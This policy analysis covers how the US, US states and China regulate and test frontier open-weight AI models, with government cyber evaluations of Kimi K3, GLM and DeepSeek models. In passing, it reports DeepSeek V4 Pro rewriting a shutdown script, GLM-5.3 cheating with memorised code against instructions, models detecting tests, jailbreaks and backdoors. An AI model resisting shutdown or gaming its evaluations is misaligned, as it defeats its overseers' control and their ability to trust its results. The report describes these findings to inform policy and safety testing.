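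The House had not voted on the FRONTIER Act by mid-September. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by September 17. One of them would impose transparency, incident-reporting and audit requirements, a description that fits the FRONTIER Act but could fit other bills too. On September 16, one of the FRONTIER Act's cosponsors urged House leaders to act immediately on AI, according to Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Any bill that this Congress doesn't pass lapses when its term ends on January 3, 2027.

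### State laws and the earlier draft

Three states have already enacted similar laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three use the 10^26 threshold and apply a revenue test only to "large" developers, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. None of these criteria depends on where a developer is headquartered.

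| Law or proposal | Size test for any duty at all | Size test for the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | None | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | Probably the same |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Over $50 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | None | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, both over 36 months |

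New York's figure comes from "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). The Illinois entry is an inference from FPF's finding that the three states and the federal draft define a large developer in broadly similar ways. The federal draft's figure is in Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

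The draft exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less, however powerful their models. The FRONTIER Act drops that minimum, so a small foreign laboratory with a model above the compute threshold would at least have to publish a report. But the Act's new spending test could exempt a company that trains strong models cheaply, which is how several Chinese developers compete. Both revenue tests also favour developers that give their models away.

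If passed, the FRONTIER Act would also prevent states from imposing new obligations on developers in the areas it covers, including transparency, audits and incident reports. The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development too, but only for three years.

### Applying the tests to Moonshot and DeepSeek

The reported White House framework leaves out Kimi K3 both because it is Chinese and because it is open-weight. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act could cover K3 only if Moonshot used more than 10^26 operations to train it. Moonshot doesn't appear to have published a total, but a rough estimate is possible.

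K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V3 uses about 5.5% of its parameters for each token (37 billion out of 671 billion), and the same share of K3's would be about 154 billion. At six operations per active parameter for each token of training text, the amount of text K3 would need to reach the threshold is:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 1.54 × 10^11) ≈ 1.08 × 10^14 tokens

That is about 108 trillion tokens, seven times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. If Moonshot used 14.8 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did, the total would be about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold but only a seventh of the American one, so the EU would presume that K3 posed systemic risk, while the FRONTIER Act and the state laws would not cover it.

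The estimate could be well off. Anyone can count K3's active parameters from the published weights, but the weights don't show how much text Moonshot trained it on or how much computing it used for reinforcement learning, which also counts under the FRONTIER Act. If K3 used all its parameters for every token, about six trillion tokens would be enough to reach the threshold.

Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold. The company's later models may have used far more.

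If a Chinese model passed the compute threshold, regulators would still need to know the developer's revenue and spending to decide which duties applied. Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek seems to have published those figures. DeepSeek did estimate that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million at chip rental prices. That excludes salaries and earlier experiments, but even a hundred such runs would cost little more than half of the $1 billion in the FRONTIER Act's test.

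The bill also counts only spending "in interstate or foreign commerce". Chips from an American supplier would presumably count, but a Chinese company could argue that salaries paid in Beijing or Hangzhou don't.

| Rule | Moonshot, for Kimi K3 | DeepSeek, for V3 |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework, as reported | Not covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, basic duties | Probably not covered, but the training compute is unknown | Not covered |
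| FRONTIER Act, duties of large developers | Unknown: depends on compute, revenue and spending | Not covered |
| State laws, duties of large developers | Unknown: depends on compute and revenue | Not covered |

Alibaba, by contrast, has yearly revenue well above $100 billion, so it would easily meet every revenue test. Only the compute and spending tests would be in doubt.

The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department raise the compute and size thresholds but not lower them, so the department couldn't correct a compute threshold that proved too high. Unlike the European Commission, it also couldn't designate a capable model that falls below the thresholds.

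### One test for models from every country

Just Security's proposal would avoid most of these gaps by making market access depend on the same safety assessment for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, American or foreign. It argues that any safety rule good enough for American models should be good enough for Chinese ones, and that treating only Chinese models as dangerous would be protectionism. It answers the objection that China might refuse to give its models to an American agency by noting that China already screens American models before they can reach its public. In the long run, it would prefer that a neutral international agency do the testing.

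In a blog post quoted by Just Security, Anthropic opposes a blanket ban on open-weight models and calls for "safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". It also wants measures to stop companies in authoritarian states from distilling American models. Just Security objects that the government could then ban Chinese models over unproven allegations while approving open models from Nvidia, Google or Mistral. It also points out that open models compete with Anthropic's products. That is a reason to look closely at the distillation proposal, but it doesn't weaken the case for testing, which would also apply to Anthropic's models.

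Other companies have been less specific. A group of 179 AI companies, later joined by OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon, asked the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models and to allow continued access "with proportionate safeguards". Just Security interprets this phrase as leaving room for safety tests. That may be right, but a company could sign the letter without supporting a compulsory test.

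The administration doesn't seem to have publicly explained why it exempts open models, so its reasons have to be inferred. Ramkumar presents the exemption as part of an attempt to make AI safe without slowing innovation, and Dahlkamp and colleagues describe a fear that heavy regulation could make the United States lose its technological race with China. They add that open models do not yet match the most advanced American ones. On this view, a review would burden American open-weight developers such as Nvidia for little gain in safety, while their Chinese competitors would not face one.

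Open models can also help defenders. After OpenAI's experimental model broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with a closed American model, which misclassified its requests as hacking and refused them. It then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, as Just Security recounts. This is a good argument against banning open models, but a weaker one against testing them, since GLM 5.2 might well have passed.

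Lower capability is a weak reason to exempt open models, because a capability threshold would leave out less dangerous models without a special exemption. It would also start to cover open models if they caught up. K3 scored near the top of industry benchmarks in July, which suggests that some open models are close. Above the threshold, the case for testing before release is stronger for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can withdraw an open model after its release.

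Voluntary testing makes the competitive argument harder to answer. If the White House asked all open-weight developers for early access, Nvidia would probably agree and Moonshot could refuse, so the burden would fall mainly on the American company. A compulsory test for every model on the American market would remove that disadvantage at home. But an American developer waiting for its results could still lose customers in other countries, where the Chinese model would already be available.

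A common test would also need a way to decide which models are "sufficiently capable". A compute threshold is easy to state, but by the estimate above, one set at 10^26 operations would probably miss K3. A capability threshold, like the NSA's, corresponds more closely to the danger, but someone has to examine a model first to find out whether it needs the full test. For a foreign model, the government may have to do that first check itself, possibly in the few days between the hosted launch and the release of the weights.

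## What does China require of foreign models, and of its own before they go abroad?

China has required approval for many public AI services since 2023, so its experience offers some evidence of how making market access conditional on approval affects foreign developers. Many leading open-weight models also come from China, but the approval system does little to test them before people in other countries can download them.

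### The Interim Measures

The main rule is the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. Under Article 2 (国家网信办, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023), they apply to anyone, Chinese or foreign, who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public inside China. Companies, universities and other institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public are exempt.

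An April 2023 draft of the Measures would have required every provider to apply for a security assessment before offering a service to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The final version requires only services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" to undergo the assessment and file their algorithms. The phrase is vague, but in practice it covers any chatbot open to the public. The law firm Han Kun (2023) considered the final Measures more tolerant of immature services than the draft.

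The assessment is mostly about what the model writes. *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services, 2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, sets out the details and lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers breaches of "core socialist values", from inciting subversion to promoting violence or pornography. The others are discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and inaccurate answers in fields like medicine.

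The tester, who may work for the provider or an outside firm, asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. A provider could pass that part by making the model refuse anything political, so TC260 also requires the model to refuse no more than 5% of acceptable questions about subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. Providers also check a random sample of at least 4,000 items of their training data by hand, and at least 96% of the sample must be acceptable.

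TC260 urged providers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, or help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But its document set no test for these dangers, which take up most of UK AISI's time. A national standard with a similar scheme replaced the document in November 2025.

### How filing became approval

Formally, a provider assesses its own service and files the results, but in practice the Cyberspace Administration and its provincial offices check the application, prompt the model themselves and decide whether the service may open. Baidu, for example, launched its Ernie chatbot for invited users in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on August 31, when it had official clearance. The Measures had taken effect two weeks earlier.

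*Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) warns that an American safety review could gradually become a licensing regime if Congress doesn't limit it. The Chinese filing shows that this can happen with little change to the legal wording, although the April draft suggests the authorities wanted something like a licence from the start.

About 2,353 firms had registered 3,739 tools by April 2025, with 250 to 300 more added each month, according to a summary of an academic paper reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange and therefore not an ideal source. According to the same summary, regulators often give rejected applicants little explanation. Most of the 3,739 entries are probably simple algorithm registrations, because only 346 services had completed the full generative AI filing by the end of March 2025, according to the Cyberspace Administration.

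### Keeping foreign services out

Under Article 20 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (available in English from AGORA), the Cyberspace Administration can ask other agencies to take technical measures against a service from abroad that doesn't comply. In practice, this means blocking the service with the national filtering system known as the Great Firewall. The regulator doesn't need a reply from the developer or have to collect a fine abroad, so it avoids the trouble the EU would have with a laboratory that ignored its letters.

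No leading American model appears to have completed the filing, and people in China can't reach ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini over an ordinary connection. But American companies also restrict access themselves. OpenAI doesn't offer its services in China and has never publicly tried to pass the test. In July 2024 it began blocking Chinese developers who had been using its models. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to any company with majority Chinese ownership, wherever it operates. The absence of American chatbots is therefore weak evidence of what the Chinese rule achieves by itself.

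Apple is a more informative case because it has a large Chinese business to protect. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in iPhones sold in China, though it was offering ChatGPT on iPhones elsewhere. Apple presumably found it easier to use a domestic model than to get a foreign one approved.

Determined users still reach foreign services through virtual private networks, which disguise where a connection leads, or by buying accounts from resellers. Blocking is therefore better at keeping foreign models out of mass-market products than at stopping skilled individuals, the kind of people that tests for hacking or weapons risks are meant to guard against.

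### Foreign weights inside China

The Chinese rules are much looser on weights. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts that many Chinese laboratories initially built their models on Llama, the open-weight family from the American company Meta. The exemption for research and development would cover this, and would also let a Chinese manufacturer run Llama on its own machines for its own staff.

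The Measures apply once somebody offers a service to the public. TC260's 2024 requirements obliged a provider building on another company's model to use one already filed with the authorities. Formally, that ruled out Llama for public chatbots, though a company could perhaps have retrained the model heavily and filed the result as its own.

Whoever hosts an open-weight model for the Chinese public has to make it comply with China's content rules, and even a Chinese model may need extra work. *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) describes a version of a DeepSeek model, made by Huawei and Zhejiang University, that avoids politically sensitive content and incitement to illegal behaviour.

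China has also blocked Hugging Face since 2023. Chinese developers download the same files from mirror sites and still upload their own models to Hugging Face for users abroad.

A country that wanted to copy China's system could write the approval requirement fairly easily, but blocking unapproved models would be harder. China relies on a filtering system that it built for censorship over more than two decades, and a government could use such a system to block newspapers as easily as untested models. Chinese users also lose access to the strongest closed models. They can manage without them because Alibaba, Moonshot and others supply close substitutes, but an equally strict rule in Kenya or Chile could leave people with very few alternatives.

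### Does China test weights before they go abroad?

The Measures don't require a developer to test a model before publishing its weights. They apply to services offered to the public inside China, and weights downloaded abroad aren't obviously such a service. Most Chinese developers also run a chatbot in China, so the authorities have probably assessed the same model or a closely related one. But that assessment mainly covers content and is done with the service's filters in place, so a foreign government can learn little from it about how the weights without those filters could help a hacker.

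Beijing has the power to stop a release. Its list of technologies that need an export licence has included some AI techniques, such as personalised recommendation, since 2020. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that the government can prevent Chinese companies from publishing weights, "whether through legal or other means", and concludes that officials did not consider the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He may be right, but the releases would also have gone ahead if nobody had examined the models for such risks.

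Analysts spent much of the summer of 2026 debating whether this tolerance would last. Z.ai's GLM 5.2 had just become the first Chinese language model to rank among the top three on leading benchmarks. Mark Witzke, who researches technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that as open-weight models neared the level of cyber and biological risk posed by Anthropic's Mythos, China might find them too dangerous to release, "especially in open form". Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected organisations in April for similar reasons. Witzke was making a forecast and did not say the government had such a plan.

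On July 17, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". His next point was about risk awareness, security and "controllability", and he closed by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster disagrees with some observers who took the call for openness as a decision to keep publishing weights whatever the risks. The phrase "open source and openness" also goes back to a 2017 government plan, from before modern language models existed. Article 3 of the Interim Measures gives development and security equal weight, and Webster thinks Beijing wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them.

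He also thinks officials are unlikely to change their minds over the often-raised possibility that open models could help dissidents organise, because the state already monitors its internet closely and the largest models need hardware worth millions of dollars. He finds it entirely possible that cyberattacks on Chinese interests would change their minds. So far, American and British government testers have rated the top Chinese models as significantly behind in offensive hacking.

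Beijing has commercial reasons to wait. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, which makes it hard to serve many users while training their next models. If they publish a model's weights, other people supply the hardware to run it, and the attention helps the developers attract investors and staff. A ban on open releases would take these benefits away from companies that the government wants to succeed.

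### What the developers disclose

Because no law requires a test before developers publish a model's weights, foreign governments depend on what Chinese developers choose to do and reveal. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could match published safety results to only 31 specific models, nine of which had results by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models, and some disclosure but no model-specific results for the other 13.

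The companies may have run other tests privately, as SemiAnalysis acknowledges. They almost certainly did for their public services in China, since the filing requires a content assessment. The count also goes back to 2021, when hardly anyone tested language models for weapons or hacking risks, and it gives weak models the same weight as powerful ones, so the share for recent, powerful models could be higher. Still, a foreign regulator that wanted to read the results before launch could have done so for about one release in a hundred.

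Some developers have begun to pay for outside tests. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tencent had the safety firms Alice and Fangcun AI test its Hy4 model before release. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, to examine the August version of its V4 Pro model. Concordia published its report in late November, so this wasn't a pre-release test.

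Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers hacking, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The testers ran the model with and without guardrails, the protective layer around it, and compared it with its April predecessor and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. DeepSeek paid for the assessment, but the two companies agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.

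V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It did better than the human baseline on some biology benchmarks. It was considerably safer than the April version.

When the testers used prompts adapted to get round the model's refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points, but people who download the weights can run the model without guardrails.

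When the testers gave the model a chance to avoid being switched off, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia often saw signs that the model recognised this kind of test as a test, so it might behave better or worse if it believed the shutdown was real.

Concordia tested only through an API, the interface other software uses to send requests to a model, and did not examine the weights. This suits an assessment of a hosted service. With an open-weight model, however, someone could retrain the weights to remove the refusals, as OpenAI did in testing gpt-oss, and Concordia's tests do not cover that attack. A foreign authority would have to consider that gap before accepting Concordia's results.

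### DeepSeek's new policy

DeepSeek has since promised to test its own models before publishing them. On December 3, 2026, the company released a summary of its policy on systemic risks. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the policy requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for releasing its weights, so a model approved for DeepSeek's website doesn't automatically qualify for download. DeepSeek will also test each model without the hosted service's guardrails before releasing its weights.

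The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Cheng Qian's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程茜, 2026), DeepSeek will assess what the model can do in each area, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. It will then compare the model with the strongest ones already available and place it in one of three tiers.

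| Tier | Comparison within one risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | An analysis of how close the model comes to DeepSeek's red lines; strict safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; approval by an internal ethics committee |
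| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | The same analysis, with a documented safety margin below the red lines; committee approval |

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that DeepSeek rates each area separately instead of ranking the model overall, so a model can be in L1 for chemistry and biology and L3 for hacking. This is sensible, since a model that is mediocre on average could still be excellent at hacking.

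Based on Concordia's findings, the August version of V4 Pro would probably have been rated L1 in every area. DeepSeek could then have published it after a standard assessment, without asking the ethics committee, even though the model rewrote shutdown scripts and its refusals were easy to bypass.

The tiers are relative, so they move whenever another company releases a stronger model. Suppose that, on some scale of hacking ability, the strongest downloadable model scores 60 and the strongest closed one scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 70 is in L2. If a competitor then publishes weights that score 75, the DeepSeek model drops to L1, although its abilities haven't changed. A reasonable argument for this is that an attacker could download the competitor's model instead. But one careless release then weakens the standard for every developer that uses the same method.

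The red lines should limit this for models in L2 and L3. DeepSeek's policy refers to categories from a framework that Concordia wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but ChinaTechNews notes that the policy relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits. DeepSeek also hasn't committed to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for the most capable models, so outsiders may have to trust the company on the most important decisions.

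The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. The policy separates the teams that evaluate models from those that manage releases. Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁, 2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep such self-imposed commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests. A committee of employees is probably a weak check in such conflicts. But DeepSeek has also promised to publish test summaries and its reasons for each release, which would make a broken commitment easier to notice.

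The separate approvals could help foreign governments too. If DeepSeek launched an L2 model as a hosted service and its committee took six weeks to decide whether to release the weights, other countries would have six weeks to examine the hosted version, compared with eleven days for Kimi K3. If the committee refused, the model would remain hosted only, and DeepSeek could still withdraw it.

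## Can a government test a foreign model without its developer's help?

A government can test a foreign model without its developer's help as soon as the public can use it. Testers can open an account on the hosted service or download the weights if the developer has published them. American, British and Japanese agencies have tested several Chinese models in these ways. But without the developer's help, they can't start before the launch, and they have published most of their results after the weights were already online.

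### What testers can do with each kind of access

Testers of a hosted service send it tasks over the internet and record the answers while the developer's filters are on. They see roughly what any customer, including a criminal, would see. But they can't easily tell a weak model from a strong model behind a good filter, because both fail the task. The developer can also read the test questions, and could in principle recognise the agency's account and treat it differently.

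Testing downloaded weights avoids these problems. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai never saw the tests. CAISI checked its setup by reproducing the scores Z.ai had reported on two public benchmarks. Anyone with the weights can also retrain a model as an attacker would, or look for warning signs in its internal calculations. But CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, so its safeguard results show only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts.

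CAISI also warned that tests of Z.ai's hosted service could give different results, especially on safeguards. A government has to test both the hosted and downloadable versions to know how safe each one is.

If the developer cooperates, testers can begin before the model is released. UK AISI lists among its publications joint British and American tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, done before their release in late 2024. A cooperating developer can also supply a version without filters, explain the best settings and fix the problems testers find. But the developer still decides how much to show them, so testers can learn less about a closed model with its developer's help than they would about an open model without it.

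| | Public hosted service | Downloaded weights | Cooperation before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Whatever the filters let through | Nearly all, if the testers have the hardware and the right settings | Nearly all, if the developer removes the filters |
| Safeguards | The whole service, including its filters | The trained refusals, and how easily an attacker can remove them | Both, with time to repair flaws |
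| Hidden behaviours | Only those that show up in the answers | Testers can also examine the model's internals and retrain it in private | The same, plus training data and records, if the developer shares them |
| Earliest start | The hosted launch | The day the developer publishes the weights | Weeks or months before launch |

### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16, 2026, and said it would publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, the British and American testers, UK AISI and CAISI, released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had run two hacking tests.

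ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Its 41 tasks use real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript in web pages. For each task, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It can earn up to 16 points per task. The easiest points are for reaching the faulty code and crashing the program. Harder ones are for reading and changing the computer's memory at will, and then for controlling which instruction the program runs next. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. A model's overall score is the share of available points it earns.

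Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of a South China Morning Post article. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20.

The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attacker starts with access to one part of the network and must complete 32 steps in order. UK AISI and CAISI estimate that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. The later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes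 simulated network attack*, so K3 was probably further behind the American models than it appears from the step counts.

But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which means the other nine averaged about step 15. The two best American models succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the result is little evidence of what K3 could do against well-protected companies.

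Ten attempts are also a small sample, so one success in ten could plausibly come from a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Even a low rate could be useful to a criminal who can afford to keep trying. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one full-length run of this test cost about $46 with GLM-5.2.

UK AISI and CAISI called their assessment preliminary. They ran only a selection of their hacking tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They didn't elaborate, but an agency might well hesitate to send its private test tasks to a Chinese company's servers. CAISI normally estimates a model's overall hacking ability from several benchmarks, but for K3 it had only ExploitBench, which made the estimate less certain. The assessment didn't cover biological weapons, chemical weapons or escape from human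 control.

The testers also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, such as filters, to measure their full capabilities. The public versions have those safeguards on, and K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The scores are therefore a reasonable comparison of underlying ability, but they exaggerate the advantage a criminal would gain by using an ordinary account for an American model instead of K3.

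### Has the gap narrowed?

In September 2025, CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. When testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Newer models have since replaced all seven of those tested.

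That December, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. On hacking and software tasks that required the model to work as an agent, it still performed worse than American models several months old.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 expressed the gap in months. To do this, it treats models like students and tasks like exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

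p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results of many models on many tasks, then looks for the American model whose ability is closest to the Chinese model's. It converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI gave V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

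In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro's closest American match was GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was as good as American models released two months earlier. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI fixed its selection before seeing the results and included tasks that weren't public. This difference is a good reason for a government to run its own tests, even when a foreign developer publishes plenty of scores.

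In July, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with an American model from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in hacking, a lag of about six months overall and four in hacking. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro lagged by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months for the open-weight models it had tested through most of 2025.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, launched GLM-5.3 on August 14. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI's September 17 assessment rated it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. GLM-5.3 scored about 9.8 points out of 16, or 61%, on ExploitBench, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). K3 had scored 32% a month before GLM-5.3's launch.

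CAISI counted the best of three tries at each task for GLM-5.3, which raises the score. Japan's AI Safety Institute allowed one try and got 8.34 points, or 52%. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of the 41 tasks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April, had scored 57% in CAISI's testing. The scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that an open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview at this skill in about four months.

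Irregular, an AI security firm, ran the released weights of GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Measuring the gap by release dates can make Chinese developers look closer to American ones than they are. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months and have far better models in the meantime. This delay matters for judging who is ahead in research, but release dates are more useful to a government worried about attacks on its hospitals, since most attackers can't use a model that OpenAI hasn't released.

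### How a wrong setting can hide a capability

The Japanese result of 8.34 points came from the institute's second attempt. In the first, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 out of 16, below the older GLM-5.2's 2.80. If the institute had stopped there, it would have reported that Z.ai's new model was much worse at hacking than its predecessor.

The testers were suspicious, so they read the logs. On 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that runs and scores an attack, so it got no credit for any attack it might have written. The testers changed three settings that controlled how the software around the model handled its reasoning, including whether the software sent earlier reasoning back to the model at the next step. GLM-5.3 then submitted something for every task, and its score rose almost fourteenfold. Because the testers changed all three settings at once, they couldn't tell how much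 each had contributed.

A developer's engineers might have spotted the problem in an afternoon. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists recommended reasoning settings for reproducing its benchmark scores. Z.ai had also reported a score of about 8.70 on ExploitBench, which is a useful check on a result of 0.61. But CAISI notes that Z.ai published no hacking scores for GLM-5.2, so this check isn't always available.

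Even competent testers get different scores for the same model. On the same 41 tasks, GLM-5.2 scored 17.5% in Japan's first test, 21.0% after the correction, 21.4% in CAISI's July assessment and 24% in the joint assessment of K3. If a rule failed any model that scored 23% or more, whether GLM-5.2 passed would depend on who ran the test.

### Behaviour that ordinary tests may miss

A high score can also be misleading. Irregular's researchers inserted flaws into open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had recalled the original code from its training, which could help it notice what had changed. Recalling code this way is useful for attacking well-known software, but the test was supposed to measure the ability to analyse unfamiliar code.

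In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and reached the correct answers that way. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports the researchers' warning that testers who grade only the answers would miss this. Irregular has also seen closed models use memorised code, and UK AISI has found cheating in all of its own hacking evaluations, so the problem isn't limited to Chinese models.

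A model may also recognise a test and change its behaviour. When UK AISI put an AI agent in a closed test environment, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was, despite initial countermeasures.

Backdoors are harder still to find. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, trained into a model, that appears only in response to a trigger such as a particular phrase or date. Research by UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that planting one by tampering with training data may be easier than people had thought. Testers who don't know the trigger could ask thousands of questions and never see the behaviour. If they have the weights, they can at least search in private and ask as many questions as they like, but finding nothing wouldn't prove that the model has no backdoor. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 covered the model's abilities, safeguards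 and resistance to hijacking, but didn't include a search for backdoors.

Test results can also depend on the language used. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking for political bias, the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. English-only safety tests could likewise miss weak safeguards in other languages.

### Are the American evaluations politically biased?

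A Chinese company has some reason to doubt that an American government body will judge its models fairly. In the NIST press release on CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The release describes the evaluation as a comparison of American and "adversary" AI, and it lists advancing American leadership among NIST's aims, which gives the agency an incentive to find that Chinese models are worse.

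CAISI's methods answer this fairly well. It publishes its settings and describes its benchmarks, many of which are public and come from universities or companies such as OpenAI. Anyone with enough computing power can download the same Chinese models and check CAISI's results on the public tests. Japan's institute did something similar with GLM-5.3, and Z.ai's own published score fell between the institute's and CAISI's.

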